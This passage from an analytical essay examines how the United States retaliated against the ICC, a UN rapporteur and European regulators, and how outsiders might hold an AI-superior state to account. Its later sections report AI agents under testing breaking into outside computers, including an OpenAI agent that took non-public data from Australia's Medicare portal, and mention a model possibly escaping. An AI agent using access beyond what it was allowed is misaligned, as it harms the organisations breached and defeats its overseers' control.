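| 23 December 2025 | Five Europeans linked to the regulation or monitoring of online platforms | Visa bans |
| August 2026 | Tomoko Akane, the ICC's president, and a senior trial lawyer | Sanctions |
| October 2026 | The ICC as an institution | Sanctions, partly suspended until April 2027 |

When US Secretary of State Marco Rubio sanctioned the two judges on 18 December, he mentioned their votes three days earlier to reject an Israeli appeal, as Common Dreams' *ICC Slams New US Sanctions on Judges as 'Flagrant Attack'* reported. Other judges could therefore see which decision had brought the penalty.

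In July 2026 Rubio announced a campaign to take the court apart "brick by brick, if necessary" (JURIST, *US to seek dismantling of International Criminal Court, Rubio announces*, 2026). The campaign included pressure on member states that rely on American military protection (Zoryan Institute, *Rubio's threat to dismantle the International Criminal Court is doomed to fail*). Rubio also argued that the court could threaten Americans who enforce immigration policy or strike boats accused of carrying drugs (Axadle, *US Announces Sanctions Against International Criminal Court President and Lawyer*). The campaign was therefore meant to prevent future cases, perhaps including one over the Caribbean boat strikes, as well as to protect the Israelis already facing warrants.

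The American objection about consent has some force because the United States, unlike Myanmar under the Genocide Convention, never agreed to let this court judge its conduct. But countries routinely try foreigners for crimes committed on their territory without asking the foreigners' governments, and the court's members can argue that they have only delegated that power to it.

On 9 October 2026 Rubio announced sanctions on the court itself. "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC," he said, according to Outlook India's *US Imposes Sanctions On ICC* (2026). The Treasury issued temporary licences for some dealings with the court. The broadest covers salaries, rent, insurance and members' contributions, among other things, and expires on 7 April 2027, according to Libnanews' *CPI*.

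The State Department described this delay as an opportunity for member states to negotiate. Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) calls it an ultimatum that would let the Trump administration decide whom the court can prosecute. As in Belgium, the threat targets governments that could overrule the judges.

### Dependence on banks, software and funding

American sanctions freeze a target's property in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with the target. They harm a judge in The Hague mainly because she and her bank depend on American companies. Many international payments pass through American banks, and a foreign bank that serves a sanctioned customer may lose access to the American banking system. A Dutch bank may therefore turn away a customer whom Dutch law allows it to serve. Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions on ICC Put Global Justice at Risk* (2026) describes such caution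 among companies outside American jurisdiction.

Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge on the International Criminal Court, lost her credit cards, and Amazon's Alexa voice assistant stopped responding to her, according to AP's *ICC slams US decision to sanction the court's president* (2026). Sanctioned officials and their families also cannot enter the United States.

The court's staff also depended on software from Microsoft, an American company. The US government can forbid Microsoft to serve the court, whereas journalists needed embarrassing evidence to make the company act against Unit 8200.

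Funding is less of a weakness for the court, because member states pay for it and the United States is not a member. But member states still need a bank that will pass on their contributions.

The court has worked hard to reduce this dependence. According to Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions*, which draws on reporting by the Associated Press and JusticeInfo, the court replaced Microsoft products with open-source software, stopped using a French insurer, and paid its staff some of their 2026 salaries early. Japan, its largest contributor, brought forward its annual payment. Diplomats have discussed asking the European Central Bank to handle the court's funds and hope to find a solution by mid-February 2027.

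Such steps reduce R but raise C. In the model, suppose a surrogate facing retaliation of 12 spends 1 on new suppliers, which cuts the harm to 4. Its total expected cost falls from 8 to 5, so it acts. That total is still higher than the 4 it would have been if R had been 4 from the start.

Human Rights Watch wants the European Union to go further and activate its blocking statute for these sanctions. The statute forbids European companies to comply with the foreign sanctions it lists. The EU had not activated it for the court by late November, and doing so might not help much. When the EU used the statute in 2018 to protect trade with Iran, many large European companies left Iran anyway because the American market was worth more to them.

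A smaller surrogate has fewer ways to protect itself. The three Palestinian organisations have no member states to pay them early. The sanctions bar American donors from funding them, and banks elsewhere have the same reason to avoid them as to avoid the judges. R may therefore be larger for them, relative to their means, than for the court. They are also much closer than the court is to the people in Gaza and the West Bank whose evidence the court needs.

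Retaliation can also harm victims directly. Deborah Ruiz Verduzco, who directs the court's Trust Fund for Victims, said the sanctions had led a partner to withdraw from a medical care project, which set the work back by over a year. The model leaves out this harm to people who had no part in the decision to investigate.

### Challenges in American courts

Francesca Albanese, an Italian, has monitored human rights in the Palestinian territories for the UN since 2022. Rubio sanctioned her on 9 July 2025 for encouraging the ICC to investigate American and Israeli officials. He also accused her of writing threatening letters to companies, including American ones, according to JNS's *US appeals court reinstates sanctions against Francesca Albanese*. In one report she had named Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Palantir among companies she said facilitated the Israeli occupation.

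UN rules prevent Albanese from suing in her own name, so her husband and her daughter, who is an American citizen, sued for her in February 2026. On 13 May Judge Richard Leon found that the sanctions probably violated her right to free speech and ordered the government to suspend them. The Treasury removed her from its list a week later. On 22 May an appeals court paused Leon's order, and the Treasury listed her again the following Wednesday, as Daily Sabah's *US reimposes sanctions on UN expert Francesca Albanese* reported.

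In mid-June the appeals court allowed the government to keep enforcing the sanctions while the case continues, without deciding whether they were lawful, according to Israel National News' *US appeals court reinstates sanctions on anti-Israel UN envoy Francesca Albanese*. UN Watch, which had filed a brief against her, said two of the judges had signalled that her free-speech claim was unlikely to succeed.

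Three ICC judges also sued the Trump administration in June. Human Rights Watch and three other organisations followed on 11 August, asking a federal court in New York to strike down the whole sanctions regime. By late November there had been seven lawsuits over the sanctions in American courts, but the sanctions on the ICC remained in place.

Opponents of the visa bans have had more success. The five Europeans banned on 23 December 2025 included Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner; Clare Melford, who runs the Global Disinformation Index; and Imran Ahmed, who heads the Center for Countering Digital Hate. The State Department accused them of trying to coerce American platforms into censoring Americans' opinions, which the five deny.

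These people fit the definition of surrogates only loosely, since they mostly judged companies rather than a state. But like other surrogates, they pressed powerful American actors on behalf of people abroad who had little say over those actors, and the US government punished them for it.

Ahmed, a permanent resident living in the United States, obtained a temporary order from a court in New York protecting him from arrest and detention. In Dawn's *Tech campaigner decries US 'punishment' after visa sanctions* (2026), he said the administration had previously arrested other permanent residents when it tried to cancel their status.

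On 14 July 2026 Judge James Boasberg blocked the wider policy of denying visas to or deporting foreign researchers who study disinformation and hate speech. He found that it probably violated the free speech of noncitizen researchers in the United States (Raymond, 2026, *US judge blocks Trump administration's visa limits for social media researchers*). Emmott, who chairs Melford's organisation, welcomed the ruling in *A victory for free speech in and about America*, but accepted that it did not settle whether the government could ban the five on other grounds.

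All of these challengers except the ICC judges relied on people or organisations in the United States. Albanese needed her family, and a research coalition based in San Francisco brought the lawsuit in which Boasberg ruled. The US Constitution gives foreigners abroad little protection, so a Palestinian organisation with no American partner would find it much harder to bring such a case.

### What the retaliation achieved

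In Belgium, the threat ended most complaints against powerful foreigners within two months. Nearly two years of American sanctions had not had that effect on the ICC. Six judges were already under sanctions when the court rejected Israel's appeal in December 2025. The trial of Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines, opened on 30 November 2026. No state had arrested Netanyahu or Gallant, and Yeni Şafak's *ICC chief says US sanctions seek to 'obstruct course of justice'* reported that Akane told the UN General Assembly in November that the warrants for both men were still outstanding.

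Albanese also continued her work. She presented a report to the UN Human Rights Council in March 2026, and in May she was still publicly urging the ICC to prosecute Israeli officials.

So far, retaliation has made these surrogates' work more expensive and sometimes slower. The court's member states moved their 2026 annual meeting from New York to The Hague because sanctions and visa restrictions would have kept people away, and they cut it from 11 days to eight (Jimenez Martinez 2026, *Governing Under Siege*). The meeting usually deals with procedural matters, but this time they had to discuss how to keep the court running.

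One reason for the difference from Belgium is that the court's members cannot change its rules quickly. Amending its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, requires the support of two-thirds of the members and then ratification. JusticeInfo estimated that they could not vote on an amendment before December 2027, eight months after the American deadline. A government that wanted to give in by the deadline would have to find a less formal way to do it.

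Some members are looking for one. According to *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (2026), diplomats told Reuters that members might "clarify" when the court can act, but there was no concrete plan to amend the statute. One idea was to exempt soldiers sent on international missions, including Americans. The diplomats thought members were unlikely to accept complete immunity for nationals of non-member states.

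Talking points at another meeting included ending the court's power to prosecute sitting heads of state. That could also protect Vladimir Putin, whom the court wants to arrest over the deportation of Ukrainian children, so a concession to the United States could leave people harmed by Russia without a surrogate too. Shelton (2026) noted in *US imposes new sanctions on ICC president, senior lawyer* that Russia has sanctioned Akane as well.

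Within about a year, seven other states decided to leave the International Criminal Court: Niger, Burkina Faso, Mali, Venezuela, Chad, Naoero (also known as Nauru) and Tajikistan. Human Rights Watch cautions that not all of these decisions can be linked to American pressure. Tajikistan, for example, gave notice after failing for a second time to arrest Putin during a visit. Withdrawal takes effect after a year and does not stop proceedings already under way, but it leaves future victims in those countries with less protection.

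The court's experience also suggests that surrogates can share the risk of retaliation when punishing all of them would harm the dominant state. The United States can easily add another judge to its list, and it had listed nine of the court's 18 judges by August 2026. Their number did little to protect any one of them, since each suffered the full penalty. Punishing 125 governments would do the United States much more harm, because it needs many of them as trading partners and allies. Official bank accounts for the court would therefore keep its payments going and also shift some of the risk from individual judges and commercial banks to governments, which the United States is less able to punish all at once.

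This evidence comes from surrogates that acted despite the risk. An NGO that decides not to send its files to the International Criminal Court may never tell anyone, so we can't count the cases that retaliation prevented. Outlook India reports that the court has closed its investigation of American personnel in Afghanistan. The first Trump administration sanctioned the court's prosecutor over that investigation in 2020. The next prosecutor, Khan, set aside the American part of it a year later, citing limited resources. Outsiders cannot tell whether he also feared further retaliation.

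The sanctions on the court as a whole will be harder to withstand. If a European central bank agrees before 7 April 2027 to hold the court's accounts, the court can probably continue at a higher cost. Without a bank, it might be unable to pay its staff, even if every judge were willing to carry on.

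## Foreign surrogates facing an AI-superior state

The United States threatened the International Criminal Court's bank accounts without relying on a lead in AI. An AI-superior state is one whose lead in AI gives it economic, military and intelligence advantages that no other state or coalition can soon match. Such a state might need foreign workers, customers and allies less than the United States does today, and it could probably retaliate with less harm to itself.

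### How large a lead

The American lead over China is probably a matter of months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023. In late 2025 it put the lag of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, at about three months. These averages are based on released models and their scores on general tests, so they exclude anything that companies or armies keep private. The gap may have changed since.

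A lead of this kind does not make a state AI-superior, because rivals soon match each advance. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two much larger advantages. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries without disrupting nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would also overturn the nuclear balance, leaving its rivals at its mercy.

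*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines a related term, decisive strategic advantage, as the ability to get one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a state could use such an advantage to stop every other country's AI programme by force and so make its lead permanent.

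All of this is forecast. Patell and Guest doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, because the state would have to reduce the expected harm from a retaliatory attack to a level it could accept, which depends on many difficult technical conditions. The main reason to take the idea seriously, which they also mention, is that a small lead could compound if AI speeds up the development of better AI. The catch-up estimates suggest that this had not happened by early 2026, but they don't rule it out for later.

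A state needs much less than a strategic monopoly to escape surrogates. Even today, the Gambia could not change American policy by suspending a treaty, and Belgium gave up its universal jurisdiction law without any threat of force. An NGO or a small country would lose whatever leverage it has over a state well before that state could ignore China's nuclear weapons.

### Rerunning the leverage model

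In the model of leverage, a state gives up a policy worth G only if p × L is greater than G, where p is the chance of a sanction and L is the loss it would cause. The table keeps G at 10 and lowers p and L, as a large lead in AI might. The numbers are again invented.

| Case | p | L | Expected loss | Does the state give up the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.3 | 40 | 12 | Yes |
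| Sanctions less likely | 0.2 | 40 | 8 | No |
| Sanctions less painful | 0.3 | 20 | 6 | No |
| Both | 0.2 | 20 | 4 | No |

Either change alone is enough for the state to keep the policy. When both happen, surrogates are far from being able to make the state drop it. With L at 20, they would need a better than even chance of imposing the sanction, and with p at 0.2, they would need a sanction that caused the state a loss of more than 50.

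A sanction is less likely when surrogates cannot find out or prove what happened. A state that plans operations with AI may involve fewer people who could later testify, and it can classify the model's instructions and records. American companies store much of the world's data, so the US government has some influence over what investigators can keep and search. Convincing fake videos make it easier for any government to dismiss a real video as fake. A large lead in AI would strengthen all of these obstacles, though none of them requires one.

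Sanctions do less harm to a state that can do without what others withhold. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that large numbers of capable AI agents could rival a skilled workforce, "effectively turning capital into labor". A country with enough chips would then have less need for foreign engineers or factories. If its economy grew much faster than everyone else's, foreign markets would also make up a smaller share of its income. Allies might matter less if autonomous weapons and better surveillance could replace bases abroad, though drones would still need landing sites.

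Reputation could weaken as a constraint in the same way. Patell and Guest point out that states usually hold one another to account through repeated dealings, because each can impose consequences later. A state with a decisive advantage might no longer care about those dealings, and a bad reputation abroad could do it negligible harm. They doubt that the harm would fall to zero, since ruling as a global tyrant has its own drawbacks. They also think American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to foreign adversaries if doing so seemed to benefit the United States.

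AI could also make retaliation easier. In the original model, five surrogates acted because they could split a fixed harm of 12. Officials now have to investigate and build a case against each judge or NGO separately. AI agents could do much of that work by tracing a target's banks, suppliers and travel, drafting the legal order and perhaps breaking into its computers. Retaliating against all five surrogates would then take little more effort than retaliating against one. Each would face the full harm of 12, so none would act.

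Automation might also make retaliation almost certain. If its probability rose from 0.5 to 0.9, a harm of 5 would be enough to deter a surrogate. The surrogate's expected loss, including the 2 it loses by acting, would be 6.5, more than its benefit of 6. A state could then keep NGOs quiet with many small penalties that would get little news coverage. Punishing governments it needed would still damage the state politically, and automation would not reduce that damage.

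AI also helps surrogates. A small NGO can use it to translate witness statements, search thousands of videos for a particular building and compare an official account with flight data. If the NGO runs an open-weight model on its own computers, no American company can cut it off, so surrogates have reason to care how far such models lag behind the leading ones. Better evidence raises p, but if L has fallen to 10 or less, even guaranteed sanctions will not change the state's conduct.

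### Satellite images of the Iran war

A government with influence over imaging companies can already limit what journalists and NGOs learn. The missile strike on the school in Minab on 28 February 2026 took place before satellite companies began restricting access to images of the Middle East. CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* (2026) describes satellite images as key to identifying what the strike had hit. Some of those images came from Planet Labs, a Californian company that sells images to newsrooms and the US government.

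On 9 March Planet told customers that it would delay new images of Iran, the Persian Gulf and allied bases by 14 days, so that adversaries could not use them to target people. In early April, at the US government's request, it began withholding all images of the region until the end of the conflict, including those collected since 9 March, as TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* reported. Planet called its compliance voluntary and said it would release some images case by case, including those in the public interest. The other large American supplier, Vantor, also limited access but said no government had required it to.

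The security concern was real, since Iran was firing at American bases. But in Internazionale's *Se si spengono i satelliti* (2026), Ollie Ballinger, a researcher who works with open satellite data, said that Iran could still get pictures from Chinese satellites, while researchers lost reliable access. He thought the companies gave way easily because Washington is their main customer. In *'It probably will start a precedent'*, Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a space security NGO, similarly argued that the restriction affected what the American public could understand more than it affected the battlefield.

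SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reports that Planet had resumed supplying images of the Middle East by early July. In November, The New York Times reported new American pressure on satellite companies to withhold detailed images of conflict zones, according to Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026).

Journalists got around the restrictions. In May The Washington Post counted at least 228 damaged structures and pieces of equipment across 15 American military sites in the Gulf. Its reporters worked out the locations of 128 satellite images published by Iranian state-affiliated media, then checked 109 of them against pictures from Copernicus, the European Union's free satellite programme. Kelevitch (2026), in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*, stresses how odd it was for the reporters to rely on pictures from the state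 that had done the bombing.

Iran had strong reasons to publish pictures of damaged American bases. It might be less keen to publish evidence of its own attacks on civilians, and perhaps no satellite operator has an interest in showing a bombed village in Yemen. Copernicus is more impartial, but its images are much less detailed. Each pixel in its best optical images covers ten metres by ten, so they can show a flattened street but probably not the hole in a roof that CBS News found on Planet's images of Minab.

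European satellite images are also subject to some American influence. The investigative group Bellingcat found that Copernicus images of Gaza, part of the West Bank and nearby areas had been arriving about 24 hours late since 28 March. The European Commission confirmed in November that it restricts some images to protect European interests but did not say which areas were affected, according to Libnanews' *Satellite images* (2026). In July an EU text had provided for delays over the Gulf of Oman at the request of the United States, but the EU later withdrew the text from its Official Journal. A day's delay is a small obstacle for an NGO writing a report but a larger one for a reporter trying to check a strike the same evening.

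NGOs and journalists would therefore keep some ability to investigate an AI-superior state, at least while other countries have satellites. They would lose leverage faster than they lost information, because the consumers, legislators and suppliers they rely on to impose sanctions would matter less to the state. NGOs and journalists also cover affected outsiders unevenly, as Amnesty's choice of countries showed. If good satellite images came only from a great power's rivals, victims whose suffering was useful to those rivals would get more attention.

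### Foreign courts

AI could make it harder to convict anyone of international crimes, most of which require proof of what a particular person knew and intended. If a model selected a target from intercepted calls and an officer approved it within seconds, a prosecutor would have to show what the officer understood about the model's errors. The state would hold the records that might contain this evidence, and no foreign judge could make it release them.

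Automated targeting might help claimants in one respect, by making systematic violations easier to prove. In the Ramstein case, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court required a serious risk of such violations, which a single family can hardly prove. A model applies the same criteria to thousands of people, so evidence of one unlawful criterion could reveal a pattern, though the family would still need someone to leak that evidence.

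European judges affected American surveillance because they could block data transfers that companies needed. They would keep that power over an AI company with European customers, offices or data centres, but would lose much of it if the company could earn nearly all its revenue at home. Courts can also act for outsiders only as far as their jurisdiction allows, so they would not help a Yemeni whose phone calls an American model analyses in Virginia.

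### Suppliers of chips and machines

Several American allies have far more leverage over AI than any court. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to print the most advanced chips. By common estimates, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures roughly 90 per cent of those chips. AI chips also need stacks of fast memory, which come almost entirely from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. SK Hynix alone had more than half of that market in 2025.

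If the Netherlands stopped selling ASML's machines to the United States, existing factories would keep running for a while, and the main damage would be to future chips. If ASML also stopped sending engineers and spare parts, production would suffer much sooner. An embargo by Taiwan would do damage even sooner. For an AI-superior state that depended on these supplies, L could be very large.

However, the probability p of an embargo is close to zero. If the state would lose 200 from an embargo that has only a 1 per cent chance of happening, its expected loss is 2. An embargo is unlikely because the places that could impose one depend on the United States. Taiwan relies on American weapons and support against China, and South Korea hosts about 28,500 American troops. ASML makes the light sources for its machines in San Diego, so the United States could stop its production in turn. The Dutch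 have used their control over the machines mainly as Washington wanted, by never licensing the most advanced ones for export to China.

The United States is also trying to reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers. Hendrycks and colleagues call for making advanced AI chips in the United States, because so much of the supply comes from Taiwan, which China could attack or blockade. TSMC announced in March 2025 that it would raise its planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion. Once all the planned factories are finished, it expects to have about 30 per cent of its capacity for its most advanced chips there. SK Hynix plans a packaging plant for AI memory in Indiana, and Micron is building memory factories in Idaho. These projects will take years and the factories will still need Dutch machines, but each one that opens reduces the loss an embargo could cause.

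A supplier with leverage is also unlikely to use it for outsiders. In October 2025 China announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, metals needed for magnets, weapons and chip-making equipment. Within weeks the United States halved one of its tariffs on Chinese goods and suspended an expansion of its export blacklist, and China suspended the new controls for a year. China had shown that a supplier can get the United States to change policy quickly, but it asked for nothing on behalf of people elsewhere whom American policy had harmed.

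Suppliers can even use their leverage against victims. In 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans they had used as forced labour during the Second World War. The next year Japan tightened exports of three chemicals that South Korean chip makers needed. Japan cited security concerns, but many South Koreans saw this as retaliation for the rulings. In March 2023 South Korea proposed to compensate the victims through a Korean foundation instead of making the Japanese companies pay, and Japan lifted the restrictions that month. Some of the surviving victims rejected the foundation's money.

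The Netherlands, for example, could act as a surrogate by servicing machines only as long as the United States investigated civilian deaths in strikes planned with AI. No supplier government has proposed anything like this, and its voters would probably object to the cost.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to restrain a bid for AI dominance through cyberattacks or even physical attacks on data centres. The threat of sabotage might well keep a state from becoming AI-superior. But this would be coercion between great powers, and it would not oblige a state that gave up its bid to do anything for the people it had already harmed.

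### European and British powers over AI models

The European Union has formal powers over the companies that would give a state its lead. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. On 29 August it sent its first binding requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned the safety and security of advanced models, and others, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright and training data. If a company's answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model.

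The Commission can fine a provider with poor safeguards up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled in extreme cases, and it is building its own secure environments for testing.

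The requests followed a summer in which AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' computers. Officials said in The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew. The Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, later confirmed that both had received requests.

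Some lawyers doubt that the act covers models still in testing. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during tests, but would if a model escaped and affected the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Companies may well challenge this reading in court. If they won, the Commission might have no power over models that companies use only internally, which could include the most capable ones.

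American retaliation has not stopped the EU from punishing American companies. In July 2026, seven months after the visa bans, the EU fined Google €890 million under a competition law. But losses for Google or OpenAI hurt the US government only indirectly. They matter to the government if the companies need European revenue to pay for their next models, and matter less if the government becomes their main customer.

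Companies could also treat Europe separately. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports an argument that the AI Act's influence abroad is not assured, because companies can confine compliance to one market more easily with AI rules than with data-protection law. A company could sell Europeans a restricted model, or none at all, while its own government used the full version. The Commission would then have protected people in Europe without changing the US government's conduct.

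The EU's AI Act is meant to protect people and markets in the EU, and it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A Yemeni family could not use it against a model that had helped to select a target. The European Commission might still help such a family by accident, if its inspectors found and publicly reported a flaw in a commercial model that an army also used.

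Britain has expertise but no comparable powers. Its AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, often before their release. American companies give it access by agreement. In 2025 it sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI fixed some of them. The institute cannot fine a company or stop a release, and a company that disliked its findings could refuse access next time.

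Such an institute could be very useful to outsiders at the information stage, because few foreign bodies know as much about what unreleased American models can do. But it works for the British government, a close American ally, and studies risks that this government considers important. It would have to share what it learned with the public, or at least with the affected people's governments, before they could act on it.

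### Australia and the Medicare breach

A recent case shows what a home state can obtain from a leading AI company. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking for data on medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model at the time. The agent took non-public statistics, but OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

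OpenAI learned of the breach in August. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister in early September. OpenAI formally told the Australian government only a week later, on 10 September, in an email to a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in late September.

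On 6 October a parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon; Altman had declined to appear. Kwon apologised and said the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported. He also said OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and he promised faster warnings.

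Less than four months after the breach, a senior OpenAI executive had flown to Sydney, admitted fault and answered legislators' questions in public, which is more than the bin Ali Jabers ever got from the United States. Australia got this partly because OpenAI wants to do business there and needs governments to trust it. The harm was also minor and embarrassing rather than deadly, so an apology did the company little damage.

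On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by government agencies. He announced a regulator that could penalise companies for breaching safety standards, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report incidents quickly. The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

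Most of this is still a plan. Albanese said the recommendations included mandatory reporting, but the government was only advised to "consider" it, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) noted. The government intends to introduce its bill in 2027. According to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report, and acknowledged that for now they decided whether to report.

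No one has penalised OpenAI for the June breach. In November it was unclear whether the company had broken any Australian law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reported that the company is not expected to face consequences. Australians have not seen the full review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. At the information stage, Australians therefore depended first on the company and then on their own government.

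Australia's government wants American AI companies to invest in the country, but it has refused them an exemption from copyright law. It also relies on OpenAI for cyber defence. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists a partnership that gives the country's verified cyber defenders access to OpenAI's advanced tools. A government in this position might hesitate to impose a heavy fine, especially if attackers were using equally capable models.

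Australian voters can punish their government if it is too lenient, so this is accountability through a home state rather than a surrogate. People in a country with a weak government or a small market would have less to bargain with. They would also get less from a state than Australia got from a company. If the agent had been working for an American intelligence agency, OpenAI would probably not have been free to send the email.

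### Coalitions of middle powers

Countries without leading AI companies of their own, which the study of twenty jurisdictions calls AI middle powers, could combine their markets. They cannot regulate a model while a company is creating it, but they may influence how the company deploys it and what the company must demonstrate. For example, companies would have to meet Australia's planned standards to operate there.

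If Australia, Canada, Japan, India and the EU all demanded the same incident reports, a company could not easily ignore them or play one against another. Joint demands would also make it harder for an AI-superior state to single out one government. But the state could still offer some members early access to its best models in return for leaving the coalition. Because automated retaliation would take little effort, it could also pressure all of them at once.

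*Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) is fairly optimistic about "technological swing states", countries that keep close ties with both the United States and China without committing to either. It argues that these states have substantial but non-coercive power because each great power wants their cooperation. That power depends on the rivalry between the two. If one of them won decisively, it would have less reason to court swing states, which would then lose influence when outsiders most needed their help.

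A coalition could try to secure promises before any state becomes AI-superior. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the United States and China could agree now to respect each other's sovereignty and share the benefits of superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly everything. While neither knows who will win, each should prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of future power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of getting them all, but once one side has won, it no longer has an incentive to share.

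The winner might then break its promise. Patell and Guest discuss ways to prevent this. In one, the United States would place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it used its advantage to threaten other countries' survival. Unlike damage to its reputation, this loss would not depend on anyone's opinion. But the assets would have to be worth more to the United States than what it could gain by breaking its promise, and those gains might be enormous.

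Middle powers could in principle serve affected outsiders by asking for a fund, held outside the leading state, to compensate foreigners harmed by its AI-directed operations. An independent panel would decide the claims, so the state could not block a payment by refusing to confirm a strike. The fund would compensate victims even if it were too small to change the state's conduct.

Existing proposals have other purposes. Patell and Guest want to reassure adversaries that might otherwise start a preventive war. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, with a council that might later admit states with significant power or specific leverage over AI development. The Netherlands or Taiwan could qualify, but Yemen would not, however many of its citizens the strikes had killed. Yemenis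 would therefore need a council member to raise their claims and keep pressing them even when it wanted concessions for itself.

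## Surrogates inside an AI-superior state

A state that could do without foreign customers and allies would still need some of its own people. Judges and legislators give its orders legal force, officials and soldiers carry them out, and engineers build the AI that gives it its lead. These insiders may keep leverage after foreign surrogates have lost theirs. But most of them have no duty to serve foreigners, and AI could take over some of the work the state depends on them to do. The United States is not AI-superior, but it has the leading AI companies, and some of its insiders have recently tested their leverage.

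### Courts, legislators and voters

American judges can order the government to free a prisoner or stop a programme, and officials usually obey. Judges have sometimes used this power for foreigners. In *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), the Supreme Court held that foreigners imprisoned at Guantanamo Bay could challenge their detention in American courts, although Congress had passed a law to prevent such challenges. But the United States held these men at a base it controlled, so they had a much closer tie to its courts than the bin Ali Jabers did. Since 2013 the Supreme Court has narrowed foreigners' access to American courts, chiefly by limiting the Alien Tort Statute to claims closely connected with the United States.

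Legislators control money and can change the law. In 2005, after the abuses at Abu Ghraib, the Senate voted 90 to 9 for Senator John McCain's ban on cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of anyone in American custody, whatever their nationality. McCain, whom the North Vietnamese had tortured as a prisoner of war, argued that such treatment damaged America's reputation and endangered captured American soldiers. Foreign prisoners thus benefited from a law that McCain could also defend as good for Americans. The act that contained the ban also restricted Guantanamo prisoners' access to the courts, which made the ban harder for them to enforce.

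Voters can remove a president, a heavier sanction than any foreign surrogate can impose. But there was little sign in the 2015 survey on drone strikes that they would do so over harm to foreigners, so a legislator who spends months on a strike in Yemen can expect little reward at the next election. Americans turned against the wars in Vietnam and Iraq partly because American soldiers were dying. If autonomous weapons keep those soldiers out of danger, voters will have one less reason to object to a war, and foreigners will lose the protection that this objection sometimes gave them.

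AI could also weaken judges and legislators directly. A court order has force because officials carry it out, even against the president's wishes. Congressional committees learn about abuses from people who took part in them or saw the files. If a government gave officials' work to AI systems loyal to the president, it would have fewer people who might obey a judge or talk to a senator.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

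A company can refuse to supply the state, as Microsoft did when it withdrew some services from an Israeli military unit. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried to limit how its own government could use its technology.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That autumn the department demanded that Anthropic drop all its restrictions and allow the military "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

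Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gave his reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, two days after meeting Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary. He wrote that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He thought the law had not caught up. He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement, because he thought current AI was not reliable enough. He had offered to help the department make it more reliable.

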